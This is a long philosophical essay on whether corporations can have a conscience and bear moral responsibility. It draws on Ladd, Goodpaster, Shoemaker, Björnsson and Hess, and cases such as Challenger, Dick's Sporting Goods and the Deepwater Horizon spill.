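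It may still be sensible to treat companies as responsible. Pettit points out that parents tell a teenager they will hold him responsible for any damage at his party, even though they doubt he can control his friends, because being treated as responsible may help him become so. He suggests that groups can develop in a similar way. In a doctoral thesis, Salviato also defends treating companies as responsible because of the effects of doing so, but argues that they lack the autonomy that real blame requires and, unlike the teenager, will never develop it. A board that expects the public to blame the company for scalding children has a reason to find out about the valve, whether or not the company is really to blame.

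## Whether a company can recognise and act on moral reasons

By Pettit's definition, a robot that stands bottles upright is an agent, but it has no conscience. A company could be an agent in this limited sense. To have a conscience, it would also have to recognise that its conduct is wrong and let that affect what it does next. It might have to feel guilt too, but that raises separate questions about consciousness. A board that recalls a water heater because the lawsuits would cost more than new valves hasn't shown either ability. To do so, it would have to treat the scalding of children as a reason in itself for the recall.

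### Ladd's machine

The philosopher John Ladd argued that no company can do this. His article *Morality and the Ideal of Rationality in Formal Organizations* (1970) is about companies, government departments and other bodies whose officials make decisions on the organisation's behalf. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. When officials decide something for an organisation, the decision is the organisation's and not their own.
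2. The decision is rational if it serves the organisation's goals, and nothing else counts for or against it.
3. Moral principles are not among those goals.
4. So morality can enter the decision only as a fact about costs and obstacles, such as how many customers would object.
5. So it is a mistake to expect an organisation to be honest or considerate, or to have any integrity.

The water heater company's board may therefore discuss the scalded children, but only as a source of lawsuits and bad publicity. Goodpaster (2022), in *Times of Insight*, quotes Ladd as saying that expecting more is "a logical mistake", like expecting a machine to follow moral principles. On this view, a manager who lets his scruples decide the matter is breaking the rules of his job.

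Ladd thought the organisational ideal was incompatible with ordinary morality, and that having to live with both alienated people from modern industrial society. He wasn't defending companies, and he also concluded that nobody, including an employee, has moral obligations to an organisation.

The premise that organisations don't have moral goals looks false, since a famine charity has one. But a moral goal doesn't guarantee moral limits on how an organisation pursues it. The charity might tell donors a false story because it raises more money, and care about honesty only when it's likely to be caught. To answer Ladd, we need an organisation whose own rules contain moral limits. For example, a company could adopt a rule against selling any product it knows will scald children, however much the product earns.

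Ladd might reply that avoiding such injuries has become another of the company's goals, but that would mean an organisation's goals can include moral requirements. If he restricts "goals" to things like profit and output, the claim that nothing else counts in an organisation's decisions is no longer true by definition. It becomes a claim about how particular organisations behave, and has to be checked against evidence. Goodpaster similarly answers that when managers leave moral principles out of a company's objectives, the omission is a failure of the institution, not a necessity.

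### What a company would need

Some companies may still be as Ladd describes. The difference, as De Haan (2022) explains in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, is moral competence. A morally competent group can understand moral reasons, connect them with the evidence it has, and control its aims and actions accordingly. It can make mistakes, but it must succeed in a wide enough range of situations. Someone who hits the bullseye once by luck doesn't necessarily have the ability to hit it. Similarly, a company that makes one decent decision because a particular director was in the room may not have a general ability to make such decisions.

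The directors of the water heater company might all believe that scalding children is wrong, but the company can't apply that belief to the evidence if the injury reports stay in the warranty department. If the board votes for a recall and nobody carries it out, the company lacks control over its actions. De Haan points out that moral insight can start with a junior employee, as long as she can pass it on to people who can act on it.

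A company's abilities to recognise and act on moral reasons depend on its procedures, so it can lose them more easily than a person can. It may never have had them if its founders restricted the board to factual questions, letting it discuss complaint rates, for example, but not whether the product was acceptable. List and Pettit thought few groups would restrict themselves like this. De Haan replies that the restriction could be in a company's interest, and that an established company could impose it on itself.

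Enron did something similar on a smaller scale. It had a 64-page code of ethics, but in 1999 its board approved an exemption that let Andrew Fastow run partnerships that did business with the company. De Haan would not excuse a company for disabling its own safeguards. People can restore the procedures, and a company that has recovered its moral competence can answer for the decision to give it up, much as a sober driver can answer for having got drunk.

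It is less clear whether the company itself understands anything or its members do all the understanding. In *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, Hormio (2024) thinks only the members can grasp new moral considerations. She still calls a company a moral actor, though not a moral agent, because it can hold and express moral positions of its own. Her invented example, Atlantis, is an online retailer that is proud of its fast deliveries and spends as little as possible on warehouse safety. Its directors may all care about injured workers, but if each can vote for only two areas of investment and too few choose safety, Atlantis's policy will treat the workers as unimportant.

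It may not matter much to the person in the warehouse whether the company itself understands moral objections or only the people in it do. If the company reliably takes up its members' moral objections and acts on them, it does much of what we want from a conscience.

### Southern Steel

Goodpaster and Matthews (1982), in *Can a Corporation have a Conscience?*, gave the best-known argument that a company can be morally responsible much as a person can. They said that moral responsibility consists of rationality and respect for others. Rationality here means having clear purposes, considering the alternatives and their consequences, and carefully working out how to carry out a decision. Respect means considering how one's actions affect other people and treating their interests as important for their own sake.

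Ladd accepted that companies can be rational but allowed them no other virtue, so the argument depends on whether they can also show respect. Goodpaster and Matthews thought that a company's structure could make it more or less responsible, whoever filled the posts. It might have ethics officers, environmental audits and someone to hear employees' complaints. These could easily be for show, and an ethics officer's reports add very little respect if nobody reads them. A safety officer who can stop sales without asking the finance department adds much more.

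Their main example was the Southern Steel Company, a real business under an invented name. In the 1960s it was the largest employer in a segregated part of the American South. Its chief executive, James Weston, had worked as a private citizen for black housing and education, and had tried to desegregate the police and local government. The company had removed barriers to equal employment in its own plants. But Weston refused to use its economic power to push banks, suppliers and local officials towards civil rights, because he didn't think that was a company's role.

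Goodpaster and Matthews accepted that a person's duties at work might differ from her duties at home, but they thought it was a double standard to hold her morally responsible only at home. One objection was that a company powerful enough to help the civil rights movement could equally help the Ku Klux Klan. They answered that power has effects even when nobody uses it, and that not acting is also a moral decision.

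This shows that Weston needed to justify staying out of the dispute, but not that he was wrong to stay out. Respect for black residents might have required Southern Steel to threaten its bank, or only to treat its own workers fairly. Goodpaster and Matthews's definition doesn't settle how far a company must go in making others behave well. The changes inside the plants are a better answer to Ladd, but the company was also under pressure from the government and the press, so it may have made even those changes for other reasons.

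Another objection was that competition would drive a responsible company out of business. The reply was that a company can earn less than the maximum without going bankrupt, and that managers already weigh profit against stability, growth and job security. This is convincing for a company with a 10% profit margin, but less so for one with a 1% margin and an unscrupulous rival.

Some critics also said that only individuals can be responsible. Goodpaster and Matthews replied that people do judge organisations, including Nazi Germany and Exxon, though people might be wrong to do so or might be speaking loosely. Goodpaster later relied more openly on an analogy, which he called the principle of moral projection. In *Tenacity*, Goodpaster (2013) says it is appropriate to look for and encourage moral qualities in organisations by analogy with those we look for in individuals. He adds that doing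 so makes sense only if the law leaves managers some discretion. The analogy is a useful guide for managers who want to build a conscience into a company, but it can't show whether they have succeeded.

Goodpaster and Matthews expected conscience to work alongside other ways of controlling companies. They thought the invisible hand of the market, the hand of government and the hand of management were all needed. *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* is more pessimistic. It argues that corporate social responsibility achieves so little because its supporters mistake companies for moral agents, and that they should treat social responsibility as a political goal. That could be good advice to campaigners even if Ladd was wrong and companies are capable of conscience, because appealing to that conscience may not work.

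### How companies lose sight of what they are doing

Goodpaster spent much of his later career studying companies whose staff stop noticing moral reasons, a condition he calls teleopathy, meaning an unbalanced pursuit of purpose. In the University of St. Thomas' *Conscience and Corporate Culture*, he describes how it develops. People in an organisation fixate on a goal regardless of the consequences, then find ways to justify their actions by that goal. They repeat this until their consciences go numb, which he calls detachment. They start to see obstacles as threats, and eventually nobody has second thoughts.

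One of his examples is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in cold weather. NASA officials objected to delaying the launch. A senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its warning. The seals failed and seven astronauts died. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights, but managers had got used to this because the shuttles had always come back.

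The fixation on a schedule and the rationalisation are fairly easy to see here. Detachment fits less well, since some of the engineers were very worried that night. Perhaps it better describes the procedure, which left the final decision to people who had learned to discount the danger.

Goodpaster compares fixation with what the American military calls channelized attention, when a pilot concentrates so hard on one thing that he misses something more urgent. Combat pilots therefore fly with at least one other aircraft, whose pilot may notice what the first has missed. A company could similarly give someone with no stake in a sales target the power to interrupt the people pursuing it. Goodpaster also advises leaders to align pay and promotion with the company's values. He admits this is awkward, because bonuses mostly appeal to self-interest.

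His account is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. If a company ignores every obstacle and succeeds, people call its staff determined rather than fixated. To find out whether fixation makes wrongdoing more likely, we would have to compare equally driven companies that did and did not go wrong, but a collection of famous failures includes only companies that went wrong. Still, the account plausibly explains why decent people might run a company that behaves as Ladd says every organisation must.

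### The corporation as psychopath

According to Hormio's summary, the law professor Joel Bakan claims in *The Corporation*, a 2003 documentary film and a 2004 book, that the law lets companies focus single-mindedly on profit and that this makes them function like psychopaths.

The film presents cases of sweatshops, pollution, deception and other abuses, and by the end it has ticked off every symptom on a list from standard psychiatric manuals for the company. The symptoms include callous unconcern for other people's feelings, reckless disregard for their safety, repeated lying and an inability to feel guilt. Bakan also consulted the psychologist Robert Hare, who designed the usual test for psychopathy, about how the traits might apply to companies.

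Bakan is right that companies often have bad incentives. The board of the company that polluted the river could fully understand that people downstream would suffer, but if it counted only the company's own costs, their suffering would affect its decision only through lawsuits and fines. This resembles psychopathy, even if no one on the board is a psychopath.

But Hare designed his test for individual people. A trained examiner normally interviews the person, studies his records and scores him on twenty items, which include juvenile delinquency and having had many short marriages. It isn't obvious how to score a company on either. The film's shorter list avoids those items but includes an inability to feel guilt. If companies can't feel anything, this symptom applies to every company and charity, so it can't help us tell a ruthless organisation from a kind one.

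The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. If 50 companies out of 1,000 have every symptom, a film-maker who picks ten of those 50 will find that all ten look like psychopaths. If she picked ten of the 1,000 at random, she would usually find one such company or none. Hare later made this objection in *Snakes in Suits* (2006), which he wrote with Paul Babiak. They compared the film's method to studying the most dangerous criminals and concluding that all criminals are psychopaths. They thought that some companies in a random set might qualify as psychopaths, but most would not.

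Bakan could answer that his claim is about the legal design of companies, not how many of them misbehave. In that case, the checklist adds little to his legal argument, whose conclusion depends on the jurisdiction. The comparison with a psychopath is also weak because a Delaware company's shareholders can vote to turn it into a public benefit corporation, while no change to a legal document can cure a psychopath.

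Comparing companies to psychopaths may also excuse the companies too much. Many philosophers think psychopaths are not fully responsible for what they do, because they may be unable to respond to moral reasons. Hormio worries that we might then demand less of companies too, a conclusion she rejects. Critics who want to hold a company fully responsible for harming its workers should be wary of the comparison.

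### Principle and public relations

In response to the Black Lives Matter movement, the software company Salesforce promised, among other things, to double the number of black employees in leadership positions and spend $100 million on black-owned businesses. A company in that position may mainly want to avoid criticism. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, the philosopher Grant Rozeboom uses the case to ask when a company deserves credit for doing the right thing. He thinks it must be directly concerned for the people affected, though it can also be motivated by profit. He also thinks a company's decision-making procedures can give it this direct concern.

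One of Rozeboom's examples is a company with a rule about its contractors. When staff write policies that might affect contractors' personal lives, they must leave room for the contractors' own decisions, ask for their views, and not ignore those views without a very strong reason. Rozeboom thinks that if staff reliably follow the rule, the company makes decisions as it would if it respected the contractors. This can be true even if nobody in the company respects them. The staff may follow the rule to earn bonuses, the chief executive may have adopted it to encourage innovation, and the finance chief may have agreed because it would reduce turnover.

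This explains how procedures can take the place of a moral motive, but the example is less reassuring than it sounds. Rozeboom says that a creditworthy agent doesn't show concern for others merely by accident. If the executives care only about innovation and turnover, they will presumably drop the rule once it stops helping with either. The company takes the contractors seriously until then, but they would be unwise to count on it. A better example would be a rule that also binds the executives, or one that stays in force when the business reasons for it disappear.

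Rozeboom (2025), in *Corporate Sincerity*, applies a similar idea to what companies say. On his account, a company is sincere when its words or actions are meant to express certain values and those values actually guide them. Outsiders can't see this directly, so they have to look at the rest of the company's behaviour. The craft retailer Hobby Lobby asked on religious grounds for an exemption from paying for some kinds of contraception for its employees. Its critics pointed out that it had spent years smuggling ancient artefacts out of Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with a biblical ban on theft. Its supporters pointed to its donations to religious charities and to its closing every shop on Sundays, which by the owners' calculation cost it millions of dollars in sales each year.

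A company's decision is better evidence of principle when it costs the company money. In February 2018 a gunman killed seventeen people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Two weeks later, Dick's Sporting Goods announced that it would stop selling assault-style rifles and would no longer sell any gun to people under twenty-one. Ed Stack, the chief executive, had learned that one of his shops had legally sold the killer a shotgun, though not the gun he used in the shooting. Stack said he didn't really care about the financial implications, and later estimated that the new policy cost about $250 million in sales. The company also destroyed about $5 million worth of rifles that it could have returned to the manufacturers.

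Suppose a principled retailer would have done what Dick's did nine times out of ten, and a retailer that cared only about its image three times out of ten. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now think it 75% likely that Dick's acted on principle. These invented figures show why the cost is good evidence of principle but not proof. Dick's also lost less in profit than in sales, and the policy may have won it some new customers.

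After the murder of twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, the company took assault-style rifles out of its main shops but then sold them at a new chain called Field & Stream. Stack and his relatives also controlled most of the shareholders' votes in 2018, so the decision may be better evidence of his conscience than of the company's. The policy would be stronger evidence about the company if it lasted under managers who had no personal attachment to it. Stack's successor as chief executive kept it in 2021, but Stack was still the chairman.

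A company that gives a business justification for a decent act may still be sincere. Directors of Delaware companies are safer in court if they say the act will be profitable in the long run, so a board acting on principle may have good legal reasons to justify it in commercial terms.

### How much pressure a company can take

Most of this debate has treated companies as either able or unable to respond to moral reasons. *Collective Moral Agency*, a recent proposal, instead examines how robust a company's moral agency is, meaning how reliably it keeps working under disturbance. It considers outside pressure, the moral standards of the surrounding society and the contributions of individual members, as well as the internal structure that earlier theories concentrated on.

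The water heater company might order a recall when it costs $1 million and sales are good, but not when it costs $10 million and a hostile bidder is promising shareholders higher profits. Or its conscience might depend on one stubborn safety officer and disappear when she retires. In both cases, the company's ability to respond to moral reasons would be fragile. A company with several independent ways of getting bad news to the board, and a charter that protected directors who acted on it, would probably keep that ability after losing a safety officer.

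De Haan points out that an ability requires success in a range of situations, but somebody still has to decide which situations matter. The range can't include every situation, because no one's conscience withstands all pressures. Nearly half the people in Falk's experiment let a mouse die for €10, and we still regard them as moral agents. A fair test of a company would leave out pressures that would defeat most people, but it would include some that the company hasn't happened to face.

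The proposal also includes a separate claim, that a company's moral status is socially constructed. One could measure how well a company's safeguards survive a takeover or a recession without believing that its moral status depends on how society sees it.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified for its social and environmental standards when it sold shares to the public in 2015. Two years later, with investors complaining about its costs, it replaced its chief executive and dismissed more than a fifth of its staff. It also gave up the certification, which it could have kept only by becoming a public benefit corporation. But in 2019, under the new management, it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries.

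## Whether conscience requires feeling

Conscience involves the capacities to recognise when one's conduct is wrong, to change course because of that, and to feel guilt. A company that reliably does the first two has those capacities, but it is hard to see how it could feel guilt.

In July 2015 seven Mitsubishi executives met James Murphy in Los Angeles to apologise for what the company had done to him seventy years earlier. Murphy was one of several hundred American prisoners of war whom Mitsubishi had put to work in its copper mine at Osarizawa. The prisoners had two hours of heating a day, and pneumonia killed many of them. When Japan's ambassador made a general apology in 2009, Murphy and many other former prisoners turned their backs and walked out. At the Los Angeles meeting one of the executives, Hikari Kimura, spoke of "a pained sense of ethical responsibility as a fellow human being",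 and all seven bowed. Murphy said he hadn't expected "so much feeling to be put into it".

LeBar thinks this case should worry people who believe that companies are moral agents in their own right. The feeling that mattered to Murphy came from the seven executives. But it was Mitsubishi that had wronged him, and presumably none of the executives had.

### Responsibility as a conversation

The case against companies goes roughly like this:

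1. To be fully responsible for what it does, an agent must be capable of guilt and indignation.
2. Guilt and indignation are feelings.
3. A company can't feel anything.
4. So a company can't be fully responsible for what it does.

The first premise comes mainly from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that people hold one another responsible through reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation, gratitude and guilt. These attitudes lead to exchanges between people that we don't have with a cat. For example, if someone breaks a promise to a friend, the friend resents it, the person who broke it feels guilty and apologises, and the resentment fades.

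*Blameworthy but Unblamable* (Shoemaker 2019) sets out the version of the argument that Michael McKenna applied to companies in 2006. McKenna compares responsibility to a conversation, in which people's actions, like their words, can express good will or contempt. Someone who replies angrily is demanding better treatment, and a competent agent understands the demand and can explain herself, apologise or change. McKenna thinks an agent needs emotions to follow this conversation, because someone who could never resent anything would not understand what resentful people were asking of her and would miss many of the moral reasons behind their resentment.

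McKenna is extremely sceptical that companies can take part. He doubts that they can "nest themselves so intimately within our social lives". He thinks we can blame particular people at the water heater company for the scalded children and make the company pay, but that we can't properly blame the company itself.

However, a company employs people who are fluent in this emotional language. If a scalded child's mother writes to the water heater company, the employee who opens the letter will know what it means. McKenna could say that this understanding belongs to the employee. Whether the company also understands presumably depends on what it does with the letter.

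### Guilt without the pang

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, grant for the sake of argument that a fully responsible agent needs guilt and indignation, but they think companies can meet this requirement without having experiences.

A functionalist account of guilt identifies it by what brings it about and what it leads to. On this account, a guilty person believes she is to blame for something bad because she acted with ill will or too little regard for others, and her attention keeps returning to it. She is inclined to admit fault, accept harsh treatment, compensate her victims and change her ways. She must be inclined to do at least some of this because she was at fault, not because she has calculated that an apology would help her reputation. The matching attitude is indignation, which leads people to demand these responses and tends to subside when they get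 them.

Björnsson and Hess argue that responsibility requires the role that guilt plays. The philosopher Paul Russell has compared people without moral emotions to people who can't feel fear. Someone without fear might know that a road is dangerous and still be slow to notice a lorry or get out of its way. Guilt similarly keeps a person's attention on moral considerations when other things compete for it, and motivates them to act on those considerations even if nobody will punish them. Björnsson and Hess accept that a responsible agent needs something that does both jobs. But if something other than guilt did both in a company, they can't see what an unpleasant sensation would add.

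The last step is to show that an organisation can have a state that plays the role of guilt. This state is called the "moral equivalent" of guilt, which leaves open whether it is guilt in the strict sense.

Their disagreement with McKenna therefore depends on what "guilt" means in the argument. If it means a painful feeling, they reject the first premise, because they don't think responsibility requires one. If it means anything that serves the same function as guilt, they reject the second premise.

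### Acme and the river

Björnsson and Hess illustrate the last step with an invented company called Acme, which makes industrial chemicals and has started a profitable new line of steel additives. A competitor, B-Corp, publishes a detailed accusation that the new line has polluted the river beside Acme's plant, causing a public outcry. Acme investigates and finds that the line uses the chemicals in question and lacks some safety measures. The records also suggest that the line has been using too much solvent. The board votes unanimously to adopt the position that Acme is responsible.

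Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. It becomes very cooperative, "even obsequious", about other environmental matters. It gives money to causes connected with the river and starts the long, expensive work of assessing the damage so that it can clean it up. Björnsson and Hess think this amounts to corporate guilt, because Acme believes it is at fault, directs something like anger at itself, makes amends and reforms.

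None of this requires anyone at Acme to feel guilty. The directors might privately think that the accusation is false, or that the harm is too small to count as wrongdoing, and still vote as they do because of the company's evidence and commitments. Employees who disagree can still carry out the new policies, just as they could make steel additives without believing in the product. Presumably, everyone at Acme could also feel ashamed while the company went on as before, in which case the guilt would belong to those individuals and not to Acme.

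Some of the change may happen without anyone planning it. After the outcry, employees become a little more careful with solvents, their colleagues approve, and being careful eventually becomes normal at Acme.

Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme may apologise and pay not just to look good, but because its settled position is that this is what one does after causing harm, even at a cost. Concern for its image may explain why it first adopted that position, but human guilt may also have evolved partly because it was useful. They think what matters is what prompts the apology now.

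That is a fair reply, but the story isn't a good test of it. Acme acts after a rival has denounced it in public, and it publicises its donations. A company that felt no guilt but wanted to protect its reputation would do the same. The story would be more convincing if one of Acme's engineers had found the leak before anyone outside knew, and the company had reported itself.

Another worry is that an angry person may want the wrongdoer to suffer, and Acme doesn't suffer. Björnsson and Hess deny that full responsibility requires the capacity for pain. They add that an organisation trying to change its values will come into conflict with its old habits, and that this disruption can satisfy the angry person as well as pain can. That seems optimistic, since someone who used to swim in the river may get little satisfaction from learning that Acme is struggling to change its habits.

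The consultant then finds that the pollution came from B-Corp's own plant, and that B-Corp probably accused Acme to avoid the blame. Acme withdraws its apologies, publishes the findings and considers how to retaliate, proposing harsher measures as B-Corp denies everything. This response is the company's equivalent of indignation, and again it needn't match what anyone at Acme feels.

### An argument that runs both ways

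Björnsson and Hess sketch the case for thinking that companies have beliefs and aims, and leave the full defence to others, such as List and Pettit. They claim that if this kind of argument works for beliefs and aims, it also works for guilt and indignation. They also assume that some real companies operate as Acme does. They think the evidence supports this, citing cases that Goodpaster collected, but they don't try to prove it.

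A claim of this form can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Velasquez, who thinks a company's intentions are no more real than a thermostat's, could accept every step from Acme's beliefs to its guilt, then argue that because a guilty company is absurd, companies don't have beliefs either. Björnsson and Hess acknowledge that some readers will take their article to refute functionalism about moral agency.

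The argument is mainly a challenge to people with an intermediate view, who would say that General Motors believed its stalling cars were a matter of customer convenience but couldn't feel guilty about the deaths. They need to explain why the argument works for belief but not for guilt.

One explanation is that beliefs mostly don't feel like anything. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) gives the example of Kaitlyn, who believes that Switzerland is a country. She relies on this belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it doesn't feel like anything to her. Guilt seems different, because we probably wouldn't call it guilt without the discomfort. Björnsson and Hess accept that guilt may be more closely tied to feeling than belief is. But they would ask whether the other features of guilt are enough for responsibility, so anyone who accepts that companies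 can have beliefs but denies that they can have guilt must show that the discomfort itself matters.

### Anger at BP

Shoemaker tries to show this with the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, Stout's example of the harm done by chasing shareholder value. Nearly five million barrels of oil spilled from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico. Shoemaker was living in New Orleans, where he says everyone was angry and nobody could work out where to direct their anger. Many people boycotted BP's petrol stations, but BP had sold the stations years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that now owned them. With no clear target, the anger soon faded.

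Shoemaker thinks people found two conflicting ideas convincing. BP seemed blameworthy, since companies make decisions for reasons and can do so badly, yet it also seemed the wrong sort of thing to be angry with. The puzzle is about cases where a company acts wrongly on a decision that no individual endorsed and for which no individual is to blame. He sets aside legal liability, which had cost BP more than $42 billion by the time he wrote, and anger at BP's executives, who are ordinary human targets.

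To find out what angry people want, Shoemaker looks at what makes them stop being angry. If a man promises to help a friend move house and doesn't turn up, he might admit he was wrong, apologise, pay for a van or promise to do better. All of these make forgiveness more likely, but according to the psychological research Shoemaker cites, the best predictor by far is sincere remorse. The man could do the other things without meaning them, and if his friend found out, she would probably take back her forgiveness, even if he had paid for the van.

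Shoemaker distinguishes remorse from guilt. Guilt moves people to repair what they have done, and he grants that a company could have an equivalent. A remorseful person goes over the events again and again, sees them from the victim's side, and finds this painful. Shoemaker thinks nothing in a company could replace this, because remorse isn't just a way of producing apologies or gathering information. When his friend is angry with him, she wants him to see what he did to her as she saw it. A company can't do that, so people angry with one are demanding something it can't give.

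Björnsson and Hess think a feeling matters to responsibility only for what it does, while Shoemaker thinks remorse matters in itself. Björnsson challenged him by asking what remorse would add to an imaginary version of BP that responds sincerely to the harm it caused. This BP writes to everyone it harmed and shows that it understands their outrage. It brings in independent investigators, does everything reasonable to repair the damage, and holds regular meetings about what it might have done differently.

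Shoemaker answers that these are all decisions and actions, which in human beings are only signs of the feelings we are looking for. If we wonder whether a person's apology was sincere, there is a fact about how she felt. A company has no feelings, so he thinks there is nothing further to discover. But Rozeboom's account of corporate sincerity does give us something further to discover, namely whether the values a company expresses actually guide what it does.

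At the end of his article, Shoemaker moves some way towards this view. He concedes that blame may demand sincerity rather than remorse, and that a company could show sincerity through a commitment device. The device would start automatically whenever the company does wrong, and would cost too much to pass as an ordinary business expense. For instance, the water heater company might bind itself to pay $1 million to the family of every scalded child within a month, without waiting for a lawsuit. Shoemaker says companies would have to do much more than they do now, but that such a device could make them accountable to some extent.

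This is a large concession, because if an expensive automatic payment can stand in for remorse, then remorse mattered because of what it showed about the wrongdoer's commitments. Björnsson and Hess could say much the same. The fading anger in New Orleans is not strong evidence for Shoemaker, since public anger at individuals also fades.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Some philosophers would avoid the puzzle by saying that blame is a form of protest. When an enslaved man angrily condemns the slaveholder, he stands up for himself, and his blame is justified whether or not the slaveholder can understand it. People could then blame BP by protesting what it did, and BP could respond by changing its policies.

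Shoemaker agrees that protest is one kind of blame, but not that it is the only kind. We may blame someone we love for a lapse even though he never doubted that we deserved better, so there is nothing to protest. And if the slaveholder were suddenly horrified by what he had done, most of us would think the enslaved man's anger had achieved something protest alone had not.

He concludes that there are several kinds of blame because there are several kinds of responsibility, each requiring different abilities.

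| Kind of responsibility | What people are judging | Typical responses | Can a company have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Character, or what the agent cares about | Admiration, disdain | Partly |
| Answerability | Judgment, or how the agent weighs reasons | Approval, disapproval | Yes |
| Accountability | Regard, or whether the agent takes other people's interests to heart | Gratitude, anger | Not as companies now are |

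Shoemaker first developed this scheme to explain mixed reactions to certain people. A psychopath who enjoys hurting others may deserve disdain for his cruelty, but Shoemaker thinks anger at him is out of place if he can't feel what his victims feel. By contrast, we can ask BP why it did what it did and disapprove of the answer, but it can't give us the acknowledgement we demand when we're angry.

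On this view, the first premise of the argument against companies is true of accountability but false of answerability, so McKenna is right about the first kind of responsibility and List and Pettit are right about the second. It also treats gratitude like anger. If the company replaced a family's faulty water heater at a loss, the family could approve of the company but would be mistaken to feel grateful to it.

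### Moral agents with nothing inside

In *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), Hess asks whether a company without consciousness could be a moral agent by Immanuel Kant's standards. Those standards are promising here because Kant had little faith in feelings as moral motives. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price. Kant gives him moral credit only if he does so because it is right, not because it is good for business or because he is fond of his customers.

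Hess considers three increasingly demanding versions of the test and thinks companies can pass them all. The easiest requires an agent to act on principles that everyone could follow and to treat people as ends in themselves. The next requires the agent to give itself these principles and to act out of respect for the moral law. The hardest also requires the agent to use insights from empathy, as far as these are necessary. A water heater company might get those insights from a nurse who has treated burned children, if it gave her a say in the design of its valves.

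Semler's argument is more general and doesn't depend on companies being agents. Semler asks us to imagine building a robot that is a moral agent without making it conscious, and argues that it could still have the four main abilities it needs: acting intentionally, having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding them.

Suppose Aleks can get home quickly by a route that would injure a bystander, or slowly by one that would hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against the quick route, and choose accordingly. Feelings help people do such things quickly, but Semler thinks none of these steps requires feeling. Moral understanding involves being able to explain why an act is wrong and apply the explanation to new cases. We understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its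 suffering is like.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz would reply that we have at least felt some pain, and that this allows us to understand anyone else's. Semler admits that all the people in these examples are conscious, and that nothing we know of has moral understanding without consciousness, so the conclusion is partly speculative. But it isn't obvious how much our own experience explains. Someone who has sometimes been sad can't claim on that basis to understand severe depression, and people who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters morally.

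Companies may be an easier case than the robot because they contain conscious people. Someone who agrees with Véliz could still accept that a company draws on its members' experience of pain. Semler takes no position on whether companies are moral agents, but says that if they aren't, lack of consciousness won't be the reason.

Semler doesn't expect to persuade people who think emotion is central to responsibility, such as Strawson and Shoemaker. Semler thinks being responsible mainly involves being able to act on moral reasons, while they think it also involves taking part in an exchange of feelings. They disagree about the first premise of the argument against companies, and no discovery about companies would settle that disagreement.

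### Borrowing the members' feelings

The third premise, that companies can't feel anything, has been disputed less. Most philosophers accept that companies have no phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be one. Eric Schwitzgebel, an exception, argues that if experience depends only on how matter is organised, then some large organised groups, including the United States, are probably conscious. Bryce Huebner thinks it unlikely that any existing group is, and suggests that experience may require faster and richer connections than people can have with one another. Huebner's view seems sensible, but it remains a guess because there is no agreed theory of consciousness.

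Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, challenges the premise differently, arguing that a company gets its emotions from its members, much as it gets its financial knowledge from them. An emotion becomes the company's when it enters the company's business through French's internal decision structure. Suppose an employee at an advertising agency is disgusted by a sleazy beer advertisement she is working on. Her disgust is only hers until she raises it at a meeting and her colleagues discuss it. It then becomes part of the agency's moral sense, even if they decide to run the advertisement. Similarly, if a student is murdered in the town where a company's directors all live, and in their sadness they vote to fund a scholarship, Rich would say that the company acted out of sadness.

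She compares this to football, where a player kicks the ball with her own foot but the goal belongs to the team. The comparison works for what emotions lead to, since the scholarship is clearly the company's. It works less well for the feeling itself, because if the player breaks a toe while scoring, the injury is hers rather than the team's.

Rich's account fits the meeting with Murphy quite well. The executives expressed their feelings while acting for Mitsubishi, so Rich could say that Mitsubishi felt remorse. But Kimura said he felt responsible "as a fellow human being", and Mitsubishi is not a human being.

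French came to hold that an employee's apology for charging a customer twice can count as the company's regret even if nobody there feels any. Rich finds this odd, because we would consider a president's apology for her country's past actions fake if we learned that she felt no remorse about them. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert takes a position in between, that a group feels remorse when its members jointly commit to feeling it as a body, even if they feel no pangs. Rich accepts this as another way for companies to have emotions, so on her account Acme needs either some people who mind about the river or a joint commitment to remorse. Björnsson and Hess require neither.

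Rich also doubts that more emotion improves moral judgment. Fear of harming children may make a company careful, but fear of bankruptcy may lead it to hide a faulty valve. Sadness about one victim can make people unfair to others. The directors' scholarship, for example, was for students from their own town and presumably did nothing for the classmates of murdered students elsewhere. She thinks companies have dampened emotions because many people contribute to each decision, and that this may sometimes make companies better moral judges than individuals.

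### Blaming a zombie

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. It says "ouch" when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. Semler uses the example to support the case for moral agency without consciousness. A zombie that has harmed someone could explain why the harm was wrong and offer compensation, and Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible.

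*Zombies Incorporated* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that nothing counts as a mental state unless its owner could experience it. Kaitlyn's beliefs about Switzerland meet this condition even when she isn't thinking about Switzerland, because she could be. A company could never experience anything, so the paper concludes that it has no beliefs or desires and only mimics an agent that has them. On this view, functionalists mistake a good imitation of a mind for a mind. The paper therefore disagrees with Björnsson and Hess at an earlier step in their argument than Shoemaker does, because it denies that a state that functions as a belief must be one.

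The paper argues against the suggestion that companies feel emotions through their members. If they did, those emotions should matter as much as any other human feelings, and we would worry about punishing companies too harshly. Since we don't, the paper concludes that companies probably have no emotions. This argument is hasty, because people do worry about what happens to a company's staff when a court punishes it severely.

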